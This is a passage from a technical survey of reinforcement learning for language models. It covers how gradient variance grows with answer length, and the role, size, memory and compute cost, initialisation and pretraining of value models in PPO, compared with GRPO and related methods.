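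Jang's covariances are between the products $R\,u_i$ and $R\,u_j$, and they can be nonzero because the reward depends on both tokens. But the bound limits their total, so for long answers the average covariance per pair can be at most about $C/T$. This average has to shrink as answers get longer, whereas quadratic growth in the variance would require it to stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore requires at most ten times as many answers to keep the variance of the batch gradient the same.

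This is only an upper limit. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues for a matching lower limit in preference-based training, where the average squared length of the gradient grows at least linearly with the number of tokens if the tokens' terms do not shrink and do not cancel one another. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked the growth by sampling 128 answers to one maths question from a 7-billion-parameter language model and computing each answer's gradient for part of the last layer. The squared distance from the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

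Length is a poor predictor of an individual answer's noise, though. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximated the sum of $\|u_t\|^2$ for answers to maths problems in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. Answers of the same length had very different sums, and a longer answer to a prompt could have a smaller sum than a shorter one. This happens because tokens the policy is sure of contribute almost nothing to the sum.

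The effect of noise on training depends on its size relative to the true gradient. Wei and colleagues call the ratio $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)/\|g\|^2$ the noise scale. When the batch size equals the noise scale, an unbiased batch gradient has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true gradient (1 would mean exactly the same direction). In simulated control tasks, they lengthened episodes 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions. With a group baseline, the noise scale rose 41-fold on a pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold on the running robot (from 144 to 4,032), which is close to linear growth. The bound guarantees such growth in the noise scale only if the true gradient does not shrink as answers get longer, and nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

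### Penalties that add up and scores without a limit

The proof assumes that the size of the total reward does not depend on the length $T$. If the total is instead a sum of bounded per-token rewards, it can grow in proportion to $T$. Its square then contributes a factor of $T^2$, which makes the bound cubic in $T$.

The KL penalty in RLHF is a sum of this kind. Most of the cubic growth comes from its average, since a 1,000-token answer incurs about twice the penalty of a 500-token one. A baseline that subtracts the expected remaining penalty removes that part and leaves only the random variation in the penalties. If they vary independently between tokens, the variance of their total grows with $T$, and multiplying by the $T$ token directions gives a contribution that grows with $T^2$. The quadratic growth therefore returns, but with a small coefficient. Suppose $\beta = 0.02$ and the log-ratio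 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per token. The total penalty then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 over 500 tokens, which is small compared with a typical spread in preference scores, but about 1.0 over 10,000 tokens, which is large enough to matter.

With per-token rewards, it also matters whether the answer is treated as one action or many. The many-action version leaves penalties applied before token $t$ out of that token's weight, because they cannot depend on token $t$ and would only add noise. Li and colleagues calculate that this halves the reward noise on average, because a token in the middle of the answer is weighted by half of the per-token rewards instead of all of them.

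Reward-model scores raise a different problem because they have no fixed range. If no score exceeds $M$ in absolute value, Wei and colleagues' bound becomes $CM^2T$, which is still linear in length but grows with the square of $M$. Doubling every score is harmless because the true gradient doubles too, but adding a constant to every score can add noise without changing the true gradient. For example, if scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to each raises their mean square from 1 to 101. Preference scores therefore need a baseline, since their zero point is arbitrary. Even with a baseline, a rare extreme score can dominate a batch, because an answer that scores 8 above the baseline adds 64 times as much to the squared gradient as a similar answer that scores 1 above it.

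### Later luck on earlier tokens

The bound limits the noise without explaining its source. For that it helps to return to the true advantages, which add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt:

$$R(x,y) - V(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t)$$

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives this identity for any environment in which an action fully determines the next state. If the next state also depends on chance, the identity gains a second sum, called luck, for the part of the return that the actions did not cause. This sum is absent when a language model writes an answer on its own, but it may appear when the model calls a search engine or runs other software.

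Without that term, one can divide the variation in the reward for a given prompt among the tokens, using the same trick as in the proof above. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the two facts needed: given the prefix, a token's true advantage averages zero under the policy that wrote it, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The product of two different tokens' advantages therefore averages zero, which leaves

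$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)^2\big]$$

The variance of a 0-or-1 reward with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95, however long the answer is. A longer answer divides this variance among more tokens. At a success rate of 0.5, the root-mean-square advantage of a token in a 1,000-token answer is only about 0.016. With a baseline equal to the prompt's value, however, every token's gradient term is multiplied by +0.5 or −0.5, and nearly all of that number reflects the effect of other tokens.

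This explains the signals for the slip at step 3 of the earlier four-step maths answer. With a plain baseline, the signal was +0.5, the sum of all four steps' advantages. With an exact value model at $\lambda = 1$, it was +0.2, the sum of the slip's own advantage of −0.4 and the +0.6 from the lucky recovery at step 4.

The table gives the average square of the number that multiplies a token's direction, for a 1,000-token answer in which every token contributes equally to the variance.

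| Multiplier | Advantages included | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward, no baseline | All tokens, plus the prompt's value | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Reward minus the prompt's true value | All tokens | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Exact value model, λ = 1 | The token itself and later ones | 0.125 | 0.024 |
| Exact value model, λ = 0 | The token itself | 0.00025 | 0.00005 |

The noise in the gradient approximately follows these numbers, as long as the length of a token's direction has little to do with the reward. A plain baseline removes most of the mean square on easy prompts. It removes 95 percent at a success rate of 0.95, compared with half at 0.5. At 0.95, most of what remains comes from the one answer in twenty that fails.

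A perfect value model at $\lambda = 1$ then removes another half, but only because the example spreads the variance evenly. If the first 100 tokens settle the outcome, it removes about 95 percent, because the later tokens get a multiplier of zero. It removes only about 5 percent if the last 100 tokens settle the outcome, because a baseline can't remove variance that comes from later tokens. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found something similar in a classical control task, where events after an action contributed much more variance than a baseline could remove by taking the action into account.

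The large reduction, by a factor of 1,000 in the example, requires $\lambda = 0$ and exact predictions, which is why bootstrapping is attractive despite its bias.

### The case that variance hardly matters in RLHF

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF has little need for such variance reduction. Plain policy gradients were thought too noisy for text because of experiments on models that started from random or weak weights. A pretrained model given a prompt puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on dialogues, the most likely token had about 60 percent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had over 90 percent, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

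We can estimate how much a concentrated policy reduces the noise with a formula from Li and colleagues. At the model's output layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability has squared length $1 - 2\pi(a_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. Its average over the policy's choices is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. This average is nearly 1 when the policy spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, 0.5 for an even choice between two, and 0.02 when one token has 99 percent and another has the rest. If the most likely token has 60 percent on average, the average squared length is between 0.40 and 0.64. So the concentration that Ahmadian and colleagues measured lowers the noise per token by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.5 compared with a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Answers two or three times as long would cancel this reduction.

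Starting from a pretrained model may help more by strengthening the signal than by reducing the noise. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks from scratch to reverse sequences made up of two distinct symbols, with a reward only if the whole output was right. When the sequence length grew from 7 to 10, GRPO's error rate rose from 14.5 to 50.4 percent and PPO's from 12 to over 95 percent. Giving PPO eight times as many answers per update did not solve the problem at length 10. Kaddour concludes that the bottleneck was extracting a signal from rare successes, not gradient variance. Random guessing gets all 10 symbols right about once in 1,024 attempts, so most batches of 100 contain no success to learn from. A pretrained model that already succeeds fairly often avoids that problem.

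### What the preference experiments measured

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument with reward models trained on human preferences. They ran PPO on Llama with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly.

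They then compared full PPO with two simpler methods. One, which they call vanilla policy gradient, keeps the value model as a baseline at $\lambda = 1$ and drops the clipping. The other, REINFORCE, treats the answer as one action and subtracts a moving average of past rewards. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's answer to the reference answer.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
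|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |

The last two rows matter most for the value model. A moving average is one of the crudest baselines, since it does not depend on the prompt, yet it did at least as well as a trained network that predicts the value of every prefix. Either the noise that the network removed was unimportant, or its predictions were too poor to remove much.

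The $\lambda$ comparison leaves the same ambiguity. A low $\lambda$ does badly whenever the value model is inaccurate, however noisy the gradient is. The results show that bias from this value model hurt more than the reduction in variance helped, but not that variance was low to begin with. The Llama runs also had conditions that keep variance down. They used batches of 2,048 answers, and the answers were short, averaging 39 tokens after vanilla policy gradient training and 16 after PPO. By the linear rule, an 8,000-token answer could have about 200 times the variance of a 39-token one. The PPO models' very short answers may also mean that PPO was run at a poor setting.

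### What later work found on long answers

Experiments with verifiable rewards and much longer answers suggest that variance matters there. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With a group baseline, training went well for hundreds of steps, then the gradient variance rose, the gradient suddenly became very large and accuracy collapsed. This sequence alone is weak evidence that variance caused the collapse, because a failing run could produce noisy gradients for other reasons. But the collapse did not occur when they used a lower-variance baseline, which gives more weight to the rewards of answers whose tokens have accumulated larger gradients. With this baseline, 4 answers per prompt did about as well as 32. Apart from a small-sample error, changing the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so the improvement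 points to variance as a cause. Wei and colleagues' finding that PPO generally beats GRPO when batches are small fits this explanation.

Later work also qualifies the result that $\lambda = 1$ is best. *Le Critique* uses $\lambda = 1$ in its main experiments but includes one comparison with $\lambda = 0.999888$ on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning puzzles. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still gets 40 percent of the final reward's weight. Averaged over two runs, the lower $\lambda$ gave clearly higher rewards than $\lambda = 1$, both with an ordinary value model and with one given information hidden from the policy. *Le Critique* warns that a coarse search over $\lambda$ can easily miss this narrow range.

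The 2024 comparison may have missed it too. In a 39-token answer, a $\lambda$ of about 0.977 keeps 40 percent of the weight at the first token. Ahmadian and colleagues tested no values between 0.95, which keeps about 14 percent, and 1. Their experiment therefore rules out heavy bootstrapping with that value model but provides little evidence about light bootstrapping.

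## The size and cost of the value model

Even if it reduces noise, a value model uses memory and computing time. Both depend on the model's size, which early RLHF projects determined mainly by choosing which weights to start from.

### Why the value model matched the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value model with the reward model's weights, so the two networks had the same architecture and number of parameters. This made sense because the reward model could already score a finished summary, and its last layer already produced one number on the right scale. The value model only had to learn to predict that score before the summary was finished. The policy was also the same size, either 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters.

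InstructGPT also initialized its value model from the reward model, but didn't match its size to each policy's. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value model of the same size, for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They decided against a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model, and because reward and value models of that size would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The value model was therefore about 29 times smaller than the largest policy and nearly five times larger than the smallest.

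The value model therefore doesn't have to be as large as the policy, though *DeepSeekMath* objects that it typically is. On maths and coding tasks, an automatic check provides the reward, so there is no reward model to copy. Trainers usually start from the fine-tuned policy instead and replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, as Kazemnejad and colleagues describe, so the value model ends up about the same size as the policy.

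Stiennon and colleagues also gave the value model its own weights. The 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences had used one network with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the value. In that design, the value loss also changes the weights the policy uses to generate text, and early in training this can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs on summarisation, separate networks got clearly higher reward-model scores. Part of the benefit may have come from better starting weights, since only a separate value model can start as a copy of the reward model.

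### The memory sum

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. With 16-bit arithmetic and the usual Adam optimizer, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. Stiennon and colleagues used 32-bit weights because these improved their reinforcement learning results, which also comes to 16 bytes (4 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for Adam). A frozen network needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each. For four models of 7 billion parameters, the sum is:

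| Model | Trained during PPO | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

Without the value model, the total is 140 GB. The value model adds 80 percent to that and takes eight times as much memory as a reward model of the same size. It raises the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs from two to four. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during the forward pass and uses in the backward pass.

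The value model's share of memory depends on the setup. A maths run with an automatic check and no KL penalty needs neither a reward model nor a reference model, so adding a value model doubles the total from 112 to 224 GB. In the largest InstructGPT run, a 6-billion-parameter value model would take 96 GB by the same calculation, about 3 percent of the policy's 2,800 GB.

Measurements agree with the sum fairly well. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on eight A100 GPUs, using preference data. ReMax, like GRPO, has no value model, and its baseline is the reward of one extra answer per prompt. DVPO, the paper's own method, uses a value model trained in advance and then frozen.

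| Method | 8B: memory per GPU | 8B: time per step | 3B: memory per GPU | 3B: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 GB | 70.2 s | 41.4 GB | 23.0 s |
| ReMax | 61.2 GB | 66.0 s | 26.9 GB | 44.1 s |
| GRPO | 64.4 GB | 57.9 s | 28.2 GB | 22.2 s |
| DVPO | 60.5 GB | 48.0 s | 27.5 GB | 13.0 s |

The 8-billion-parameter runs split all weights, gradients and optimizer states evenly across the eight GPUs, so a trained value model should add 16 GB per GPU. PPO used 15 to 18 GB more than the other three methods.

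### The extra computation

A forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token for a network with $N$ parameters, and a backward pass about $4N$. The value model runs forward once to supply predictions for the advantages, then forward and backward to train, for a total of $8N$. The rest of the PPO step takes about $14N$ if all four networks have the same size:

- $2N$ for generating the token
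- $2N$ each for the reward model, the reference model and a second pass that records the policy's token probabilities
- $6N$ for training the policy

The value model therefore accounts for 36 percent of the arithmetic, or 8 parts in 22. Reusing each batch four times, as Stiennon and colleagues did, raises its share to 45 percent.

Running time is not exactly proportional to the number of operations, because a model must generate tokens one after another but can train on all positions of an answer at once. Kazemnejad and colleagues report generation speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, or 0.2 milliseconds per token. At 40 percent of that GPU's peak speed, the value model's $8N$ operations take about 0.45 milliseconds per token. So when generation runs at full speed, the value model can take more time than generating the answers.

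Measured step times are consistent with this but don't isolate the value model's effect. DVPO's steps were 32 percent shorter than PPO's at 8 billion parameters and 44 percent shorter at 3 billion, but DVPO also drops the reward model's forward pass. GRPO's steps were 18 percent shorter than PPO's at 8 billion parameters and only 4 percent shorter at 3 billion. At 3 billion, ReMax took twice as long as GRPO even though it samples two answers per prompt and GRPO sampled five, so the number of answers doesn't easily explain the timings. Differences in the software or in how a batch is defined for each method probably contributed.

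Wei and colleagues made a more careful estimate for agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with hidden tests setting the reward. They counted only the GPU time each part of training needs, excluding idle time. With 2,048 attempts per batch, GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less GPU time than PPO. Even this difference slightly overstates the value model's share, because GRPO also saves time by skipping training on groups of attempts that all earn the same reward.

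### Shared weights, adapters and offloading

Sharing the policy's network removes nearly all of the value model's extra memory and computation. A value output on a network with 4,096 numbers per position needs only about 4,096 extra weights, and the policy's own forward pass supplies its input. However, sharing causes the interference that Stiennon and colleagues found. A trainer can block the value loss from changing the shared layers, but then the value output has to use features that the network learned for predicting and choosing tokens. Wei and colleagues mention SAPO, a 2026 method for training agents, whose value model still shares the policy's backbone.

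Adapters keep the weights mostly separate while using much less memory. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each large weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. If the thin matrices hold 1 percent of the parameters, a 7-billion-parameter value model takes about 15 GB instead of 112, with 14 GB for the frozen weights and 1 GB for the adapter. When the policy, value model and reward model are all adapters on the same base network, they share one 14 GB copy of it. That copy can also act as the reference model when the adapters are switched off, so all four models take under 20 GB.

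The saving in computation is smaller. Every token still passes forward through all the layers, and the error signal still passes back through them. Training skips only the gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers the value model's computation from about $8N$ to $6N$. An adapter also limits how far the value model can move from its starting point, which could matter when the policy changes a lot. Wei and colleagues compromised by freezing the value model's full-attention layers during reinforcement learning and training the rest.

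Offloading moves data to the computer's main memory while the GPU doesn't need it. It suits PPO because the networks run in turns. Generation uses only the policy, so the value model's 112 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer states can stay in main memory during that phase. With eight GPUs, each moves 14 GB, which takes roughly half a second at 25 GB per second. This is a small delay in a step of 50 to 70 seconds. Offloading leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation, and it prevents the value model from running at the same time as the other networks.

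### Smaller value models

InstructGPT had already paired a large policy with a much smaller value model. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairings systematically on maths problems with automatically checked answers. The policies had 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, the value models had 0.6 to 8 billion, and all came from the Qwen3 family.

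A single value model of 0.6 billion parameters helped an 8-billion-parameter policy improve, but less than a full-size one did. Averaging the predictions of two small value models barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. Liu and colleagues then sampled several answers to each prompt and trained each value model on a different half of them. This made the two models' predictions differ more, and the policy improved more when trained with their average.

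The full method, AsyPPO, also uses the disagreement between the two value models. It skips the policy update at the 20 percent of tokens where they agree most, on the theory that little is left to learn there. It also leaves the 20 percent where they disagree most out of the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its token choices varied.

A single 1.7-billion-parameter value model failed with the 14-billion-parameter policy, although it had worked with an 8-billion-parameter one. Using either one 4-billion-parameter value model or two 1.7-billion-parameter models restored learning. Two 4-billion-parameter models gave the best results, averaging about 3 points above GRPO on four maths benchmarks. InstructGPT had a much larger gap in size between its policy and value model, which suggests that the limit is not a fixed ratio between the two. Its 6-billion-parameter value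 model may be capable enough for that task, or preference training may not need as capable a value model.

AsyPPO used about 20 percent less peak memory than PPO with a full-size value model, and each step took about 20 seconds less. By the memory sum, using two 4-billion-parameter value models reduces the total for the trained networks from 448 to 352 GB, or by 21 percent. Using two 1.7-billion-parameter value models reduces it to 278 GB, or by 38 percent.

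The 3-point gain is weak evidence that small value models predict well, because the two filters also raise scores. In one test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, skipping the tokens with the most agreement added about 6 points. Liu and colleagues also list the small number of random seeds as a limitation. Like group baselines, the method needs several sampled answers per prompt, because it has to split them, and 32 worked best.

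In these experiments, the best score with the 8-billion-parameter policy rose steadily with the size of the two value models, and Liu and colleagues recommend the largest that fits in memory. Huang and colleagues saw a similar trend on preference data, where their value models picked the better of two answers 64 percent of the time at 3 billion parameters, 68 percent at 8 billion and 71 percent at 13 billion.

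### A value model trained once and frozen

Decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO) trains the value model before reinforcement learning begins, then freezes it. Huang and colleagues train it on the same preference data that would otherwise train a reward model. It learns to predict the final score from every prefix, and it also receives examples of a policy's other answers to indicate how that policy writes. During reinforcement learning, they use its prediction for each token directly as the advantage.

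One frozen network thus replaces both the reward model and the value model. With 7-billion-parameter models, the policy needs 112 GB of memory and the reference and value models need 14 GB each. This adds up to 140 GB, the same as for GRPO. The measured memory saving over PPO was 23 percent at 8 billion parameters and 34 percent at 3 billion, somewhat less than the 30 to 40 percent in the paper's summary.

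Scores did not suffer. The table gives results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.5 / 11.5 | 13.4 / 10.9 | 15.1 / 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 11.7 / 11.1 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 19.4 / 19.6 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 24.7 / 27.4 |
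| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 / 35.0 | 34.1 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

Huang and colleagues justify freezing the value model by arguing that no new human judgements arrive during reinforcement learning, so training it then can add nothing that the preference data did not already contain. This is true of what people prefer, but the true value of a prefix also depends on how the current policy would finish it, and every newly sampled answer carries information about that. Their formal proof of equivalence assumes the disputed point, that the frozen model stays close to the true value for the current policy.

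They also report that the frozen model is more accurate than PPO's value model. With Llama 3 8B, the frozen model gave the higher value to the better of two answers from a held-out set 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for PPO's value model. But this test measures how well a model judges finished answers, many of them written by other models, and PPO doesn't train its value model for that task.

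Freezing the value model also removes PPO's safeguard at $\lambda = 1$, where the observed reward enters every advantage. DVPO never scores the answers that the policy writes, so nothing corrects a persistent error in the value model. The runs were fairly short, at 10,000 prompts, and used a KL penalty to limit drift, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the predictions to go out of date. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest periodically updating the value model with new preference data.

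### The price of several answers per prompt

A group baseline needs several answers per prompt, which means more generation if the number of prompts stays fixed. Huang and colleagues' formulas make this assumption, so $n$ answers per prompt require $n$ times as much generation. Wei and colleagues instead held the total number of answers constant. For a batch of 2,048, PPO attempted 2,048 tasks once each and GRPO attempted 128 tasks 16 times each. The amount of generation is then about the same, but each GRPO update covers fewer different tasks.

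Memory is the tightest limit when training has to fit on a few GPUs. In Huang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs, PPO filled 79 of the 80 GB on each card. If training and generation share the same GPUs, removing the value model can also speed up generation, because the freed memory can hold more unfinished answers at once. A model like Llama 3 8B stores about 0.13 MB for each token of an unfinished answer, so 16 GB of free memory has room for about 15 more answers of 8,192 tokens. Adapters, offloading and group baselines all reduce the GPU memory needed.

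On a large cluster, memory for the model states is rarely the problem. The 252 GB for four 7-billion-parameter models comes to about 4 GB per GPU when divided among 64 GPUs. The main drawback of the value model is then its training time, which is about the same as the policy's. A smaller or frozen value model reduces this time, but offloading doesn't.

For agents, the main constraint is usually the number of attempts. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, generation took about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU time, and each attempt also occupied a separate sandbox, whose processor time they did not count. A value model adds relatively little to this compute, and at smaller batch sizes it saved more GPU time than it used. Their totals exclude training the value model before the main run, which took about half a GPU-hour for maths but about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks. That is a substantial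 addition to a small PPO run of 91 GPU-hours, unless several runs reuse the trained value model.

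## Starting weights and training targets for the value model

A value model is worth using only if its predictions are good early on, because PPO uses them from the first update. Much of their quality depends on which weights the model starts from, what target it learns to predict, and which loss measures its errors, all of which are chosen before joint training.

### Why a reward model is a poor starting point

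Early RLHF projects started the value model as a copy of the reward model. But the reward model's loss applies only to its output at the last token, so nothing trains its outputs at earlier positions. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation results with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and found that the outputs before the end were almost always negative in all their reward models. In their example, the outputs at the first three tokens of a summary are −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, and the last three are −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. Only the 0.65, at the end-of-text token, is a valid score.

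These outputs also carry little information. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether ordinary preference reward models could pick the better of two answers from the first half of each. Seven models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters chose correctly 48 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. With the full answers, they chose correctly 84 to 94 percent of the time.

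Yuan and colleagues blame this starting point for PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 32B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of reasoning before answering. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The automatic check ignored the reasoning and looked only at the final answer, so it had no built-in preference for short answers. Their explanation runs as follows:

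1. The reward model gives unfinished text a low score, and the score is lower the less of the answer there is.
2. A value model copied from it therefore predicts rising values along the answer, so the one-step prediction errors are positive even at tokens that did nothing useful.
3. GAE adds up these errors over the tokens that follow, so early tokens get the most inflated advantages.
4. The policy comes to favor the tokens that appear early, its answers shorten, and it loses the long reasoning it started with.

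If the value model's predictions rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, the resulting errors add about 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.08 to that of a token with ten steps left.

Yuan and colleagues plotted the rising values and the inflated early advantages, but they say less about why these should shorten answers. A more direct explanation is that bootstrapping favors shorter answers when the value model's predictions are too low. Suppose the average reward is 0 whether the policy stops now or writes 100 more tokens, but the value model predicts −2 for all unfinished text. Stopping now gets an average advantage of +2, because the actual reward is 2 higher than the prediction. At $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing gets only about 0.01, because the advantage mostly compares one low prediction with another. Training then favors stopping, although both choices are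 equally good. At $\lambda = 1$, both get +2, so that setting might have prevented the shortening without any change to the starting weights. The VC-PPO experiments do not test this.

Starting the value model from the reward model did no such damage in summarisation. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did this with $\lambda = 0.95$, and a GPT judge still preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. They recommend this initialisation because it improves the first updates. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so they could not get much shorter, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to its initial version. The harm that Yuan and colleagues found probably depends on long answers.

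### Pretraining on answers from a frozen policy

VC-PPO's remedy is to train the value model alone before the policy starts to change:

1. Freeze the policy that reinforcement learning will start from and keep sampling answers from it.
2. Train the value model to predict each answer's final reward from every prefix.
3. Stop when the value loss and the explained variance level off, then save the weights and reuse them in later runs.

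Explained variance compares the prediction errors with the spread of the observed returns:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - \hat V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant prediction and negative for predictions worse than a constant. Yuan and colleagues write that both measures should reach low values, which must be a mistake, since explained variance rises as predictions improve.

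Freezing the policy keeps the true values fixed, which makes training the value model an ordinary regression problem. The loss fell rapidly at first, then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the first phase as the predictions moving into the right numerical range, and they think the value model learned which tokens improve an answer's chances in the second. A brief warm-up might complete only the first phase.

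They compared three pretraining lengths by how the policy scored, after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces, a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

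Fifty steps were too few on every measure. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower AIME score at 150 steps to overfitting, but the other three measures hardly changed or improved slightly, so this is weak evidence for an upper limit on the number of steps. With pretraining, the answers no longer got shorter.

Later recipes differ in how much pretraining they use. *VAPO* used 50 steps, *Le Critique* used 20, and *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of value losses, used 30. *VASPO* (2026) instead made two passes over a fixed set of sampled answers. Batch sizes also differ, so step counts do not directly indicate how much data was used.

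### Starting from the policy instead

On automatically checked tasks, the value model usually starts as a copy of the policy. This avoids inheriting the reward model's low scores for unfinished text, but the new output layer starts with random weights, so the first predictions are arbitrary.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured the effect on a 4-billion-parameter model that solved maths problems. They used one answer per prompt and trained the value model for only 10 steps before policy updates began. At that point, explained variance was about −3 on plain maths and −5 when the model could also run Python code. A value of −3 means that the variance of the errors is four times that of the returns. Explained variance reached zero after roughly 30 to 36 steps.

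Training lagged behind GRPO but did not collapse. On plain maths, average AIME accuracy was 11.1 points lower at step 200 and 1.7 points lower at step 500. With Python, the value-model run was 6.0 points behind at step 100 and 1.4 points ahead at step 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the early lag to the untrained value model. That explanation fits the Python runs, where the deficit was present from the start, better than the plain maths runs. On plain maths, the gap opened after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

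The Li2SAO method replaces pretraining the value model with a temporary group baseline. For the first 60 to 150 steps, the system samples eight answers per prompt and the policy learns from GRPO's advantages. Meanwhile, the value model learns to predict how far each answer's reward lies above or below its group's average. This stops the value model from lowering its loss just by recognising easy prompts. Once it ranks correct answers above wrong ones reliably enough, training switches to one answer per prompt and GAE.

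| Method, AIME average at step 500 | Plain maths | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| Value model, 10-step warm-up | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 |

Other groups have scaled up pretraining. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) call a larger pretraining dataset essential to their method, which helped train the open model GLM-5.2. They publish no comparison without the larger dataset, so the runs by Bai and colleagues are the closest available.

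*Le Critique* suggests pretraining the value model on answers from several policies, so that it can adapt as the policy it is trained with changes. *S3AC* (2026) tested this on a 35-billion-parameter model. A value model pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths had higher explained variance and lower loss early in joint training than one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers. The gap later narrowed. The two datasets also differed in size, so the variety of policies may not explain the whole benefit.

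*S3AC* also found that the new output layer, with only 2,048 weights, accounted for more than 99 percent of the squared gradient norm during the first 10 updates. This layer's gradient scales with the network's internal activations, whereas the gradients for the layers below are multiplied by the output layer's small starting weights. Many trainers limit the total gradient norm for stability. Because the output layer makes up nearly all of that norm early on, its gradient can trigger the limit and shrink the updates to the rest of the network. The output layer's starting scale and the limit therefore need tuning together.

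### The conflicting evidence from preference rewards

Nikulkov's experiments, by contrast, are evidence against value pretraining, and they are the closest test of it with a preference reward model. A value model copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the value model improved gave significantly worse results than training both from the start. If the frozen steps counted toward the length of the run, the policy had less time to improve, but even then the inaccurate early predictions did less harm than the delay.

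Nikulkov instead improved the reward model by adding two loss terms that pull its output at each token toward the answer's final score and toward the output at the next token. This raised the largest model's accuracy on half-finished answers from 60 to 89 percent without lowering its accuracy on complete ones. A value model that starts from these weights predicts well from the first training step.

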